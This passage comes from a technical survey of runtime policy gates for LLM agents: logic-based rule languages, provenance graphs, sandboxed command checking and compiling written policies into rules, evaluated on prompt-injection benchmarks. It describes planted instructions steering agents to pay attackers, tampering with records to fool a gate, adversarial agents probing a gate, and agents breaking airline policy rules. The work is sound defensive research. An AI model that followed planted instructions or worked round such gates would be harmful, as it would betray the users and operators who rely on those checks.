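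Sometimes a call fits a pattern in more than one way. In one of Tiffany and colleagues' examples, the agent has to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and both tasks begin with a search of the inbox. After two searches, the gate keeps both possible pairings of searches with tasks. When the agent forwards message 9, the Acme invoice, the gate keeps only the pairing that assigns the invoice task to the search that found it.

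A language model writes a new Sapien policy for each task, using the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything from outside. Text that the agent reads later can affect whether a call passes the policy's tests but cannot change the tests. The exception is a request such as "do the tasks on my list", where some of the instructions are in another document. The policy then has a gap that the model fills after the agent fetches the list.

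Temporal logic offers another way to refer to history. Kekatos and colleagues use MonPoly, an existing program that checks a log of events against formulas about the past. In its notation, a payment violates the payee policy if it matches

    transfer(p) AND NOT ((NOT rejected(p)) SINCE confirmed(p))

This means that someone is paying *p* and the user either never confirmed *p* or has since rejected it. The formula covers any number of payments and does not restrict other calls, whereas Sapien's pattern forbids every call it does not mention. MonPoly can also limit how old an event may be, so a policy could require a confirmation from the last 24 hours.

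### Rules on where data came from

Suppose a user has one agent that answers email and another that pays bills. The user confirms the plumber's account to the email agent, which passes the confirmation to the paying agent. The paying agent's own calls include no confirmation, so a rule that checks only those calls would block a legitimate payment. The gate also has to distinguish a real confirmation from a message containing only a claim that the user has given one. Solving both problems requires a record of which events influenced the payment and who produced them.

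FORGE, the gate that Palumbo and colleagues designed, keeps this record as a graph. Each message, tool call and result is a node, with an arrow to every later event that may depend on it. The policy is in Datalog, a database language whose rules look much like those of ASP. The payee policy takes four rules:

Behind(e, a) :- DependsOn(a, e).
    Behind(e, a) :- DependsOn(a, x), Behind(e, x).
    Confirmed(a, p) :- Behind(e, a), UserConfirms(e, p).
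    Deny(a) :- SendMoney(a, p), not Confirmed(a, p).

The first two rules follow the arrows backwards for any number of steps, so a confirmation counts even if it passed through five agents. The third rule accepts only confirmations in the user's own messages. The gate still needs a program to decide whether a message such as "yes, that's the plumber" confirms account 4471, which brings back the problem of labelling.

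FORGE tends to draw too many arrows rather than too few, because it treats everything in a model's conversation history as a possible influence on what the model writes next. Palumbo and colleagues call this conservative, which is true for rules that *deny* a call because of some influence. But the payee policy *permits* a payment because of an influence, so extra arrows make it more lenient. This does little harm here, since the confirmation must still name the payee, but a rule that required only "some approval" could accept an approval given for something else.

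The language allows `not` only before conclusions that other rules have already settled. This prevents two rules from each applying only if the other doesn't, so every policy has exactly one outcome for a given set of facts. If the rules derive both a permission and a denial, the denial takes precedence. Policy writers therefore have to write exceptions into the ban itself, because adding a permission doesn't override it. If the rules derive neither, FORGE applies the operator's chosen default.

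| What the rules can refer to | Payee policy |
|---|---|
| One call | works if another program maintains the list of payees, or if the gate asks about every payment |
| A sequence of calls | works if the user confirms through a tool whose calls the gate records |
| Where data came from | works even if the user confirmed to another agent |

Tiffany and colleagues say that Sapien's patterns can also cover several agents working at once. But the order of events alone does not show whether one influenced another, and they mention rules about influence as a possible extension.

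### How many attacks the gates stop

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents handle simulated bank accounts, office documents, chat and travel bookings. It has 97 ordinary tasks and plants instructions in the material that agents read while doing them. Palumbo and colleagues ran it five times with GPT-4o, with 949 attacks each time. In these results, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which makes the model less likely to follow planted instructions:

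| Gate | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.9 s |
| List of tools for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.4 s |
| FORGE, labels on the whole conversation | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.2 s |
| FORGE, origin of each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.7 s |

The policy in the third row refuses any consequential call once the conversation contains untrusted text, so an agent that has read one outside email can do little afterwards. The policy in the last row checks where individual arguments came from. If untrusted text may have influenced a payment, the account number must appear in the user's request or in a list of known destinations. This check is weaker than the payee policy, because a request such as "do not pay account 4471" also contains the number. Further rules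 check that the user asked for that kind of action.

The last policy stops nearly as many attacks as the stricter one and completes almost twice as many tasks. When nobody is attacking, it still completes about a quarter fewer tasks than an agent without a gate, which many users would notice. The mean time rises by 30% but the median time by only about 6%, so a minority of slow runs probably accounts for most of the delay.

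AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when the gate blocked every harmful call. Without these, the rate in the last row falls to 0.2%. In all the remaining successes, the agent recommended an attacker's hotel to the user, which involves no tool call for the gate to check.

A gate can also help an agent finish its task. In simulated customer service for an airline, where following the company's rules is part of the task, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5%. The gate explains each refusal, so the agent can correct its mistake. The gain was largest for GPT-5.2, which rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. The gate's median decision took less than a millisecond.

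Another test used five agents that must get a supervisor's approval before searching drug records. In 15 trials, they made 40 unapproved requests without the gate and none with it. With the gate, all 15 answers were still correct, and the mean time rose from 59 to 67 seconds. The refusal message told the agent to keep requesting approval until it came, so the test shows that agents can follow a procedure, but not how they behave when a supervisor denies approval.

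Tiffany and colleagues evaluated Sapien more harshly. They assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and looked for any sequence of calls that the policy allowed and that achieved the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, with policies written by four different models, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for a list of permitted tools. Depending on the model, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than with no policy.

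Toolathlon is a harder benchmark, with longer tasks and over 600 tools. The attacks misuse tools that the task needs, so a list of permitted tools is of limited use. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 attacks, while the list ruled out 32%. The agent's success rate stayed within 4% of its rate without a policy.

Sapien's main drawback is that it makes tasks take longer. An average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds, compared with 12 to 62 without a policy, mostly because a model had to write the policy first. On Toolathlon, the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds. Tests written in ordinary code took less than a millisecond per call. Some policies also use a language model to answer narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, and these checks took much longer.

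FORGE's 0.9% is not comparable to the 5% to 7% of attacks that Sapien does not rule out. The FORGE figure depends partly on how often GPT-4o fell for the planted instructions, while Sapien's is the share of attacks that would remain possible if the model resisted none of them. Sapien's worst-case figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a bank account, because it does not depend on how well one model resists one kind of attack.

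### What the record has to contain

Checking a rule about past events requires a record that contains the relevant facts. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by running MonPoly on agent runs that other researchers had already recorded. They began with five general rules, each requiring prior approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting, paying or sending data out.

On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. They flagged 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that build up over several ordinary-looking calls. Stopping the agent whenever a rule flags a run would interrupt about three in ten harmless runs, which would be very annoying. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using these rules only to choose which runs a person should review.

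The temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these results. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs records an approval, because the user sends one message at the start and never gets a turn to approve anything. The rule "no payment without an earlier approval" therefore flags every payment, as a list of risky words would. STAC gives users several turns, but only 3 of its 483 attacks contain an approval before the harmful step.

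The payee policy is therefore impossible to test on AgentDojo as it stands. Kekatos and colleagues used a substitute, under which a payee is acceptable if the account already appears as a sender or recipient in the user's banking records. For the banking tasks, the results were as follows:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
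| Payment to an account not in the records | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The difference in the second column is between 11 runs and 6, out of only 25 harmless runs. Across all the models in the AgentDojo collection, the substitute rule cleared 75 of 700 harmless banking runs that the general rule had flagged. The extra information about the payee makes the rule more precise, though it still flags any legitimate payment to someone new.

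The record must also be trustworthy. Agents read text that outsiders can write, and a gate that mistakes such text for a banking record can accept a payee it should reject. In the researchers' tests, such tampering defeated the simple version of the rule in 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They then changed the rule to accept an account only if it came back from a lookup the agent had actually made. This stopped the tampering they tested and did not change either column of the table. Because the two versions give identical results on ordinary runs, a benchmark must include tampering to show which one is safe.

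*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that checks policies outside the agent's own environment and keeps a log in which later changes can be detected. This protects entries after they are written, but it doesn't ensure that they were true when written.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every recorded event have twelve fields, including the time, the recipient, the source of the data, an identifier for any approval, and the state before and after the action. The two states would show what each action changed, which is some of the information that gates lack. But the approval field will stay empty in any benchmark whose users cannot reply. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations in which agents must ask before changing anything, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain the user's permission before the change. τ-bench does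 not label attacks, so researchers would need to combine its conversations with attacks like those in AgentDojo.

### What Tether's proof covers

The arguments of `send_money` are enough to tell what the call will do, but this isn't true of a call that runs a Python program, which may read files, contact other computers or start further programs. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that their tests on arguments cannot handle such tools well. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for agents that type commands into a Linux terminal. The gate first runs a command in a disposable copy of the file system to find out what the command does.

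Tether records the requests that the command makes to the operating system and holds back anything the command tries to send over the network. It translates the record into eleven types of *abstract action*, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits all of these actions, Tether applies the command's changes. Otherwise it discards them.

Unlike most gates, Tether also models what these actions do, though only to labels that say how sensitive or trustworthy each file is. In one example, a company's inventory is sensitive and a status report is public:

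1. The agent uploads the report. Tether allows this.
2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, and labels the report sensitive.
3. The agent repeats the command from step 1. Tether denies it.

In action-language notation, step 2 follows a law such as `copy(x,y) causes sensitive(y) if sensitive(x)`. The label acts as a fluent that records what happened earlier, as "officer c has authorized mission m" does in AOPL. Tether cannot detect which bytes a program used, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, it treats the data as having moved from the first to the second. This causes some false alarms. For example, a search through every file on the disk counts as reading the secret ones.

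The policy language is embedded in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Some of the proofs concern the language itself and hold for every policy written in it:

- If one rule denies an action, adding more rules cannot permit it.
- If a policy requires another policy, nothing it permits can violate the required one.
- The order in which the author lists the rules makes no difference.
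- A denied action leaves the labels and the agent's recorded privileges unchanged.

Agentao's procedure, which applies the first matching rule, would fail the third of these. Other proofs establish seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy that the team used in its experiments, and these hold for sequences of permitted actions of any length. For example, secret data never reaches an outside computer, and an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data can no longer gain administrator rights.

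All of these theorems are about abstract actions. They assume that the operating system, the recording software and the initial labels are correct, and they do not show that Tether translates real commands into the right abstract actions. The team instead tested the translation, using automatically generated commands and an adversarial agent that tried to defeat the gate.

In the automatic tests, a program generated chains of file operations, picked a random way to carry out each one, and compared Tether's verdict with the correct verdict. The adversarial agent succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third version. The tests uncovered bugs in the translation, which the proofs don't cover, and the team fixed them.

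The team also replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which agents do system administration and software engineering, some of them with a hidden harmful goal. These are the results for runs whose actions Tether can model:

| Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

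A monitor based on Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones in the same set. When the team gave it Tether's policy to read, these figures fell to 89.2% and 3.5%. The comparison favors Tether somewhat, because the team refined Tether's policy on runs from the benchmarks and left out runs that Tether cannot model. Replays also cannot measure how many tasks an agent would complete after a refusal. Sistla and colleagues say their recording software slowed the experiments and suggest faster replacements.

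Beyond these runs, they found that 28.2% of cases in the first benchmark and 22.1% in the second depend on what a text or program means. For instance, an agent that may edit a file can write harmful code in it, and the abstract action is the same as for good code. Sapien has the same weakness, since over 80% of the attacks that its policies failed to rule out on each benchmark depended on meaning. A gate can use a language model to judge the content, but the verdict then depends on that model's judgment, and the rules can no longer guarantee it.

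## Translating written policies into formal rules

A gate enforces the rules its operator supplies, and most organizations keep their rules in ordinary prose. Turning that prose into logic is hard because readers fill in much of the meaning. The airline policy in τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service tests, shows several of the difficulties.

One sentence in a written policy lets customers cancel a flight "if any of the following is true" and lists grounds such as a booking made in the last 24 hours. Taken literally, the sentence permits cancellation on those grounds and doesn't address any others, so AOPL would class a cancellation on another ground as underspecified. But human readers take it to forbid other cancellations.

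Another sentence reads "Basic economy flights cannot be modified," but a different clause lets basic-economy customers change their cabin if they keep the same flights.

The policy also requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking, but doesn't specify whether one "yes" can cover several changes announced together. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that 66.3% of an agent's changes violated the policy if each change needed its own "yes", and 36.8% did if one "yes" covered all the changes announced together.

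Careful readers can disagree about what kind of rule a sentence contains. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, cite a test in which two annotators sorted policy sentences by type, with an agreement score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. A sentence such as "The system displays the list" could be an obligation or just a description of what the system contains.

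### The AOPL-P translator

Tummala's traffic rules reach the solver through a Python program that turns a text file of AOPL-P rules into ASP. Whoever writes that file has already done the interpreting. The speeding rule, for example, enters the translator in this form:

    r1(L1,L2,S,S1): normally ¬permitted(drive(L1,L2,S))
        if speed_limit(L1,L2,S1), S > S1 + 5, S1 < 55

As Tummala and Inclezan describe it, the translator then does the following:

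1. It splits the rule into label, conclusion and conditions.
2. It marks the rule as defeasible if it finds the word "normally", and as strict otherwise.
3. It looks for variables in the label that the action does not mention. Here that is S1, so it adds the fact about the speed limit, which gives the solver the possible values of S1.
4. It replaces comparisons such as `S > S1 + 5` with terms such as `gt(S, S1+5)`, because ASP does not allow a comparison inside another fact.
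5. It writes out the facts that describe the rule, along with any penalties and preferences.

Automatic translation avoids a lot of clerical work and the mistakes that come with it. But if an author forgets to write "normally", the translator produces a strict rule and cannot detect that the author meant to allow exceptions. A person therefore has to check every rule against the original policy. Tummala and Inclezan's English version makes this easy because it contains phrases such as "strictly obligated" and "by a defeasible rule", which a real traffic code would not.

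### Compiling a policy into a gate

NOMOS has a language model read the policy but restricts what the model can write. A person first prepares a vocabulary of conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy". Each condition comes with code that evaluates it, the arguments it needs and the tools that can satisfy it. The compiler then works in four passes:

1. Split the document into clauses.
2. Have the model express each clause in the form "block these tools when this condition holds", using only the vocabulary. Do this five times.
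3. Check every candidate rule, repair or reject the faulty ones, and keep those that a majority of the five runs produced.
4. Output the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

Only the second pass uses a language model. The finished gate uses none, and it decides in microseconds.

The third pass checks names in the rule against the list of tools and their arguments. In the retail policy, the model turned "authenticate the user" into a ban on every tool until the user is authenticated. The ban covered the two lookup tools that perform authentication, which would have made authentication impossible, so the compiler removed those two tools from the rule. In the airline policy, the model's rule required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only look up or calculate something, and the compiler removed these from the rule too.

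Such faults were common, and the checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer. When Yu and colleagues switched off the whole pass in a separate experiment, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. But the compiler checks each rule for deadlocks separately, so it would still accept two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

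They tested the gate with a small open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, as the agent. In the baseline, the agent had the policy in its prompt and no gate. A separate set of hand-written rules identified the violations:

| | Airline, prompt only | Airline, with gate | Retail, prompt only | Retail, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that violate the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Same, if one "yes" covers several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
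| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The differences in the last row could be due to chance, but the gated airline agent did significantly better on a stricter measure, which counts a task only if the agent completes it in all of two, three or four attempts. It also made fewer changes (116 compared with 353) because the gate refused so many. Agents using the compiled airline rules completed slightly more tasks than agents using the 16 hand-written rules (42.8%).

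The compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 broke two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules. One limits where refunds may go, and the other bars customers from exchanging an item for an identical one. A reviewer therefore has to go through the original document clause by clause, looking for missing rules as well as wrong ones.

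### One airline rule, from text to gate

From "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the model produced this candidate, here in neutral notation:

    block update_reservation_flights when cabin_is_basic_economy

The compiler confirmed that the condition is in the vocabulary, the tool exists, and the tool takes the reservation number the condition needs. The rule passed every check. When the agent tries to change a basic-economy reservation, the gate refuses the call and returns the rule's number and the original policy sentence, so the agent can try something else.

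The checks do catch some faulty rules for this tool. The compiler rejected five candidate rules that applied an insurance clause to the tool, because the clause's condition needs an argument the tool doesn't have.

A rule can also be well formed and mean the wrong thing. To find such errors, Yu and colleagues replay recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate completed its task, and count how many of its calls each rule would have refused. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before asking the customer to pay it. The compiler turned this into a ban on sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the policy allows one. In the replay, this rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests, above the 90% threshold that triggers a warning.

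The basic-economy rule also has the wrong meaning, but the replay did not flag it. The same tool changes both flights and cabins, so the rule blocks cabin changes that the policy allows. In the sample the team examined, all 15 calls that the rule refused were attempts to change only the cabin. At least four of these refusals were wrong, and the reviewer found other objections to the remaining 11 calls, such as the payment method. The compiled rules together refused 31 of 43 calls to this tool in successful conversations, which is below the warning level.

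Comparing the compiled rule with the hand-written one did not reveal the error either, because the hand-written rule contained it too. The team found the error by following up objections from a language model that had reviewed the refusals with access to the whole policy.

In AOPL, one more condition would repair the rule:

    ¬permitted(update(R,F,C)) if basic_economy(R), new_flights(R,F)

Here R is the reservation, F is the requested flights, C is the requested cabin, and `new_flights(R,F)` means that F differs from the flights already booked. A test in which a basic-economy customer upgrades and keeps the same flights would have caught the error. But someone has to think of that test, and anyone who did would probably have written the rule correctly.

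Errors can also be in the code that defines a rule's vocabulary. A banking policy that the team wrote for AgentDojo bars any change the account holder did not ask for, and the compiled rule uses a condition named `action_requested_by_user`. The condition's code accepts any payment to a payee in the transaction history. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent made a payment the attacker had asked for, though the money went to a known payee and not to the attacker. A reviewer who reads only the rule will think it matches the policy, so someone has to review the code for each condition too.

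### Translating the rule back

Turning the formal rule back into English and comparing it with the original is a more direct test of meaning. Habib and colleagues do this for access-control policies. A language model fills in a template for each sentence, recording who may, must or must not do what, and under which condition. Ordinary code turns the completed template into a formal policy. The software then writes each rule back in English, and a language model judges whether the source sentence supports it.

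On 714 sentences from four public datasets, 95.7% of the translations were faithful, compared with 83.9% to 90.3% for other methods. The check flagged 10.5% of the sentences (about 75) for human review, including 26 of the 31 mistranslations. A reviewer would find a real error in roughly one in three flagged sentences and would never see the other five mistranslations. The check still did far better than the group's earlier tests, which examined only the structure of the formal policy and caught 9.2% of deliberately planted errors, such as allowing access to a patient's whole record when the sentence allowed access only to the patient's identifier.

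Back-translation would probably not have caught the basic-economy error. "Changes to basic-economy flights are forbidden" matches its source sentence, but the exception is in another clause, and Habib and colleagues' judge gets only the source sentence and the two before it.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate rules from two Texas statutes into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A formal tool then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Disagreement is a good warning sign, but a model that misreads a sentence the same way twice will pass this check. Palumbo and colleagues hide the original sentence from the model that does the back-translation, so the model cannot repeat it. They also have a model judge the gate's decisions on recorded runs, and acknowledge that this measures agreement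 with the model's reading of the policy rather than with an independent human specification.

### A language model writes the ASP program

NOMOS rules can only block a tool. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, translate a whole policy into an ASP program, which can also calculate things such as a baggage fee:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 reads the policy once and writes the program, together with a form that lists the facts the program needs.
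2. For each question, another model fills in the form. It does not see the policy.
3. Ordinary code turns the form into ASP facts.
4. The solver clingo computes the answer sets, and more code turns them into a decision.

They compared this with putting the policy in the model's prompt. To test robustness, they also reworded every question in six ways, for example by adding misleading details or a frustrated tone. These are the results with GPT-OSS-120B answering questions or filling in forms:

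| Domain | Policy in prompt | Same, reworded | Policy as logic | Same, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38% | 27% | 100% | 98% |
| Income tax | 7% | 0% | 31% | 29% |
| Basketball transfers | 25% | 22% | 48% | 46% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 94% | 96% | 93% |

A third approach, policy as code, has a model write the policy as an ordinary program. Nair and colleagues cite other researchers' results for this approach, which reach at most 44% on airline fees, but did not run it themselves.

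The comparison with prompting favors the logic approach, because a stronger model, Opus 4.7, wrote the ASP programs but was never prompted to answer the questions itself. The prompted models' responses in the first three domains also averaged between 28 and 63 tokens, which leaves little room to work through an income-tax calculation. A strong model that reasons at length would probably do much better.

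The tax results suggest that the program itself is faulty. All four models that filled in forms scored exactly 31%, although one of them, Granite 4.1 8B, is far smaller than GPT-OSS-120B. They also had identical scores at each of three levels of difficulty (58%, 28% and 7%). The most likely explanation is that the models usually filled in the form correctly, but the program they shared gave the wrong answer. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their programs have known gaps in coverage. Robustness to rewording helps little here, because the program gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded.

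This method doesn't automatically compare the program with the policy, so a person has to read the ASP code or test it on cases with known answers. Someone must also decide what the policy leaves open. For 94 of the 300 airline questions, the program had two or three answer sets because the rules do not determine which bag travels free. The team had the solver choose the cheapest result, which an airline might not have chosen.

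Models can also make mistakes when filling in the form. Granite recorded a flight from Wuhan as a domestic US route, which lowered the fee from $2,314 to $2,249. In another case, it copied $29,314 as $29,114, and the tax was off by $1,956.

Logic doesn't help with the workplace rules because they are simple and the hard part is applying them to a message. For example, one message was a reminder that vaping before meetings is against the rules, but Granite's answers led the program to classify it as unsafe, and the solver cannot correct a misjudgment like that.

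### Keeping conflicting evidence visible

AOPL expects every fluent to be true or false, but the evidence about a fluent may be missing or contradictory. Yang, Wu and Ji (2026), in *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning*, place an intermediate form called MONIR between the text and ASP. It records evidence for and against each fact separately, which gives four possibilities. Applied to the rule that officers may not command missions they authorized, they work out as follows:

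| Evidence that the captain authorized the mission | State of the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| only for | applicable | taking command is forbidden |
| only against | out | the rule does not forbid it |
| none | pending | the report includes "undetermined" |
| both | contested | still forbidden, and the report includes "conflicted" |

The method has these steps:

1. A person or a language model turns the standard into structured records, with exceptions as separate rules that exempt someone from a named rule.
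2. A person reviews the records before they become ASP.
3. The software checks that no rule depends on a result that the same rule could later overturn.
4. Clingo applies the rules in stages.
5. A separate reporting policy turns the results into verdicts such as "compliant" or "conflicted", and can give several at once.

The reference version of the reporting policy also reports a conflict when one rule requires something and another forbids it, so it would flag the captain who is ordered to command a mission they authorized.

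Reviewing the records should be easier than reviewing ASP code, because wrong facts, misread exceptions and programming errors are in different places. However, the design applies an exemption even if the evidence for it is contested. If one file lists the captain as a colonel and another does not, the colonels' exemption removes the ban, and the only warning is the "conflicted" verdict. A gate that ignored that verdict would let the captain take command.

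Yang and colleagues prove that evaluating fixed evidence takes polynomial time. When facts are missing, it is NP-complete to decide whether they could be filled in so that a design is non-compliant. They report no tests on real standards, so the method's accuracy is unknown.

### The case for interpreting rules at the time of action

All of these methods settle what a rule means before the agent acts. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) argue in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* that this cannot be enough, because laws, social norms and military doctrine are often ambiguous or contradictory in practice, and no designer can foresee every situation in which they will clash. They accept that designers can resolve many contradictions in the wording ahead of time, but they focus on rules that are consistent as written and yet cannot all be followed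 in a particular situation.

In one scenario, an unmanned ship has a standing order to stop pirate attacks. Pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the unmanned ship can reach only one in time. Ranking the rules does not help, because all four duties come from the same rule. An AOPL policy would entail four obligations, and the unmanned ship would violate at least three of them whatever it did.

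To choose which ship to defend, the agent needs information that is not in the rule. In 1,000 simulated runs, it saved more ransom money by estimating how much difference it could make at each ship than by going to the nearest or most valuable one. If a command memo then announces that more merchant ships now carry water cannons, an agent that cannot take the memo into account may defend a ship that could have defended itself and leave a defenseless one unprotected.

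This is a strong example, because no rewording of the duty would tell the ship where to go. Another scenario is weaker. The ship has urgent orders to return to port when its crew discovers that a sailor has fallen overboard, and fuel is limited. An agent that weighs the rescue against the orders sometimes turns back after it has spotted the sailor, which most people would find appalling. Jones and colleagues show that the agent does nearly as well overall if it never abandons a sailor it has seen. But that is a rule, and an AOPL author could write it in one line:

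    obl(rescue(S)) if spotted(S)

The scenario therefore supports writing better rules at least as much as it supports interpretation.

Jones and colleagues list the kinds of knowledge that an interpreting agent would need, such as how reliable a message is and what a tool could do outside its usual purpose. They did not build such an agent for this study or ask people what they would do in its place. The evidence from the airline tests is discouraging. The agent with the policy in its prompt was free to interpret the rules and broke them in at least a third of its changes. Yu and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge a sample of changes against the policy. It disagreed with their rule checker 77 times, and the records showed that it was wrong about the facts in 30 of these cases. For example, it objected to cabin changes because flights might already have departed, although all of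 them were in the future. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes. But if an agent has the authority to reinterpret its rules, an attacker can try to persuade it to do so, which isn't possible with a gate.

Interpreting rules at the time of action adds little when they concern recorded facts, such as whether a customer said "yes". It is more useful when the rules leave several options open or cannot all be met. The ship's policy could strictly require it to rescue a sailor it has seen and leave the choice between the four merchant ships to a planner or an officer. The simulated attacks last up to 30 minutes, so a ship in contact with its command might have time to ask. Jones and colleagues' argument is most convincing for a ship that has lost contact and must choose by itself.
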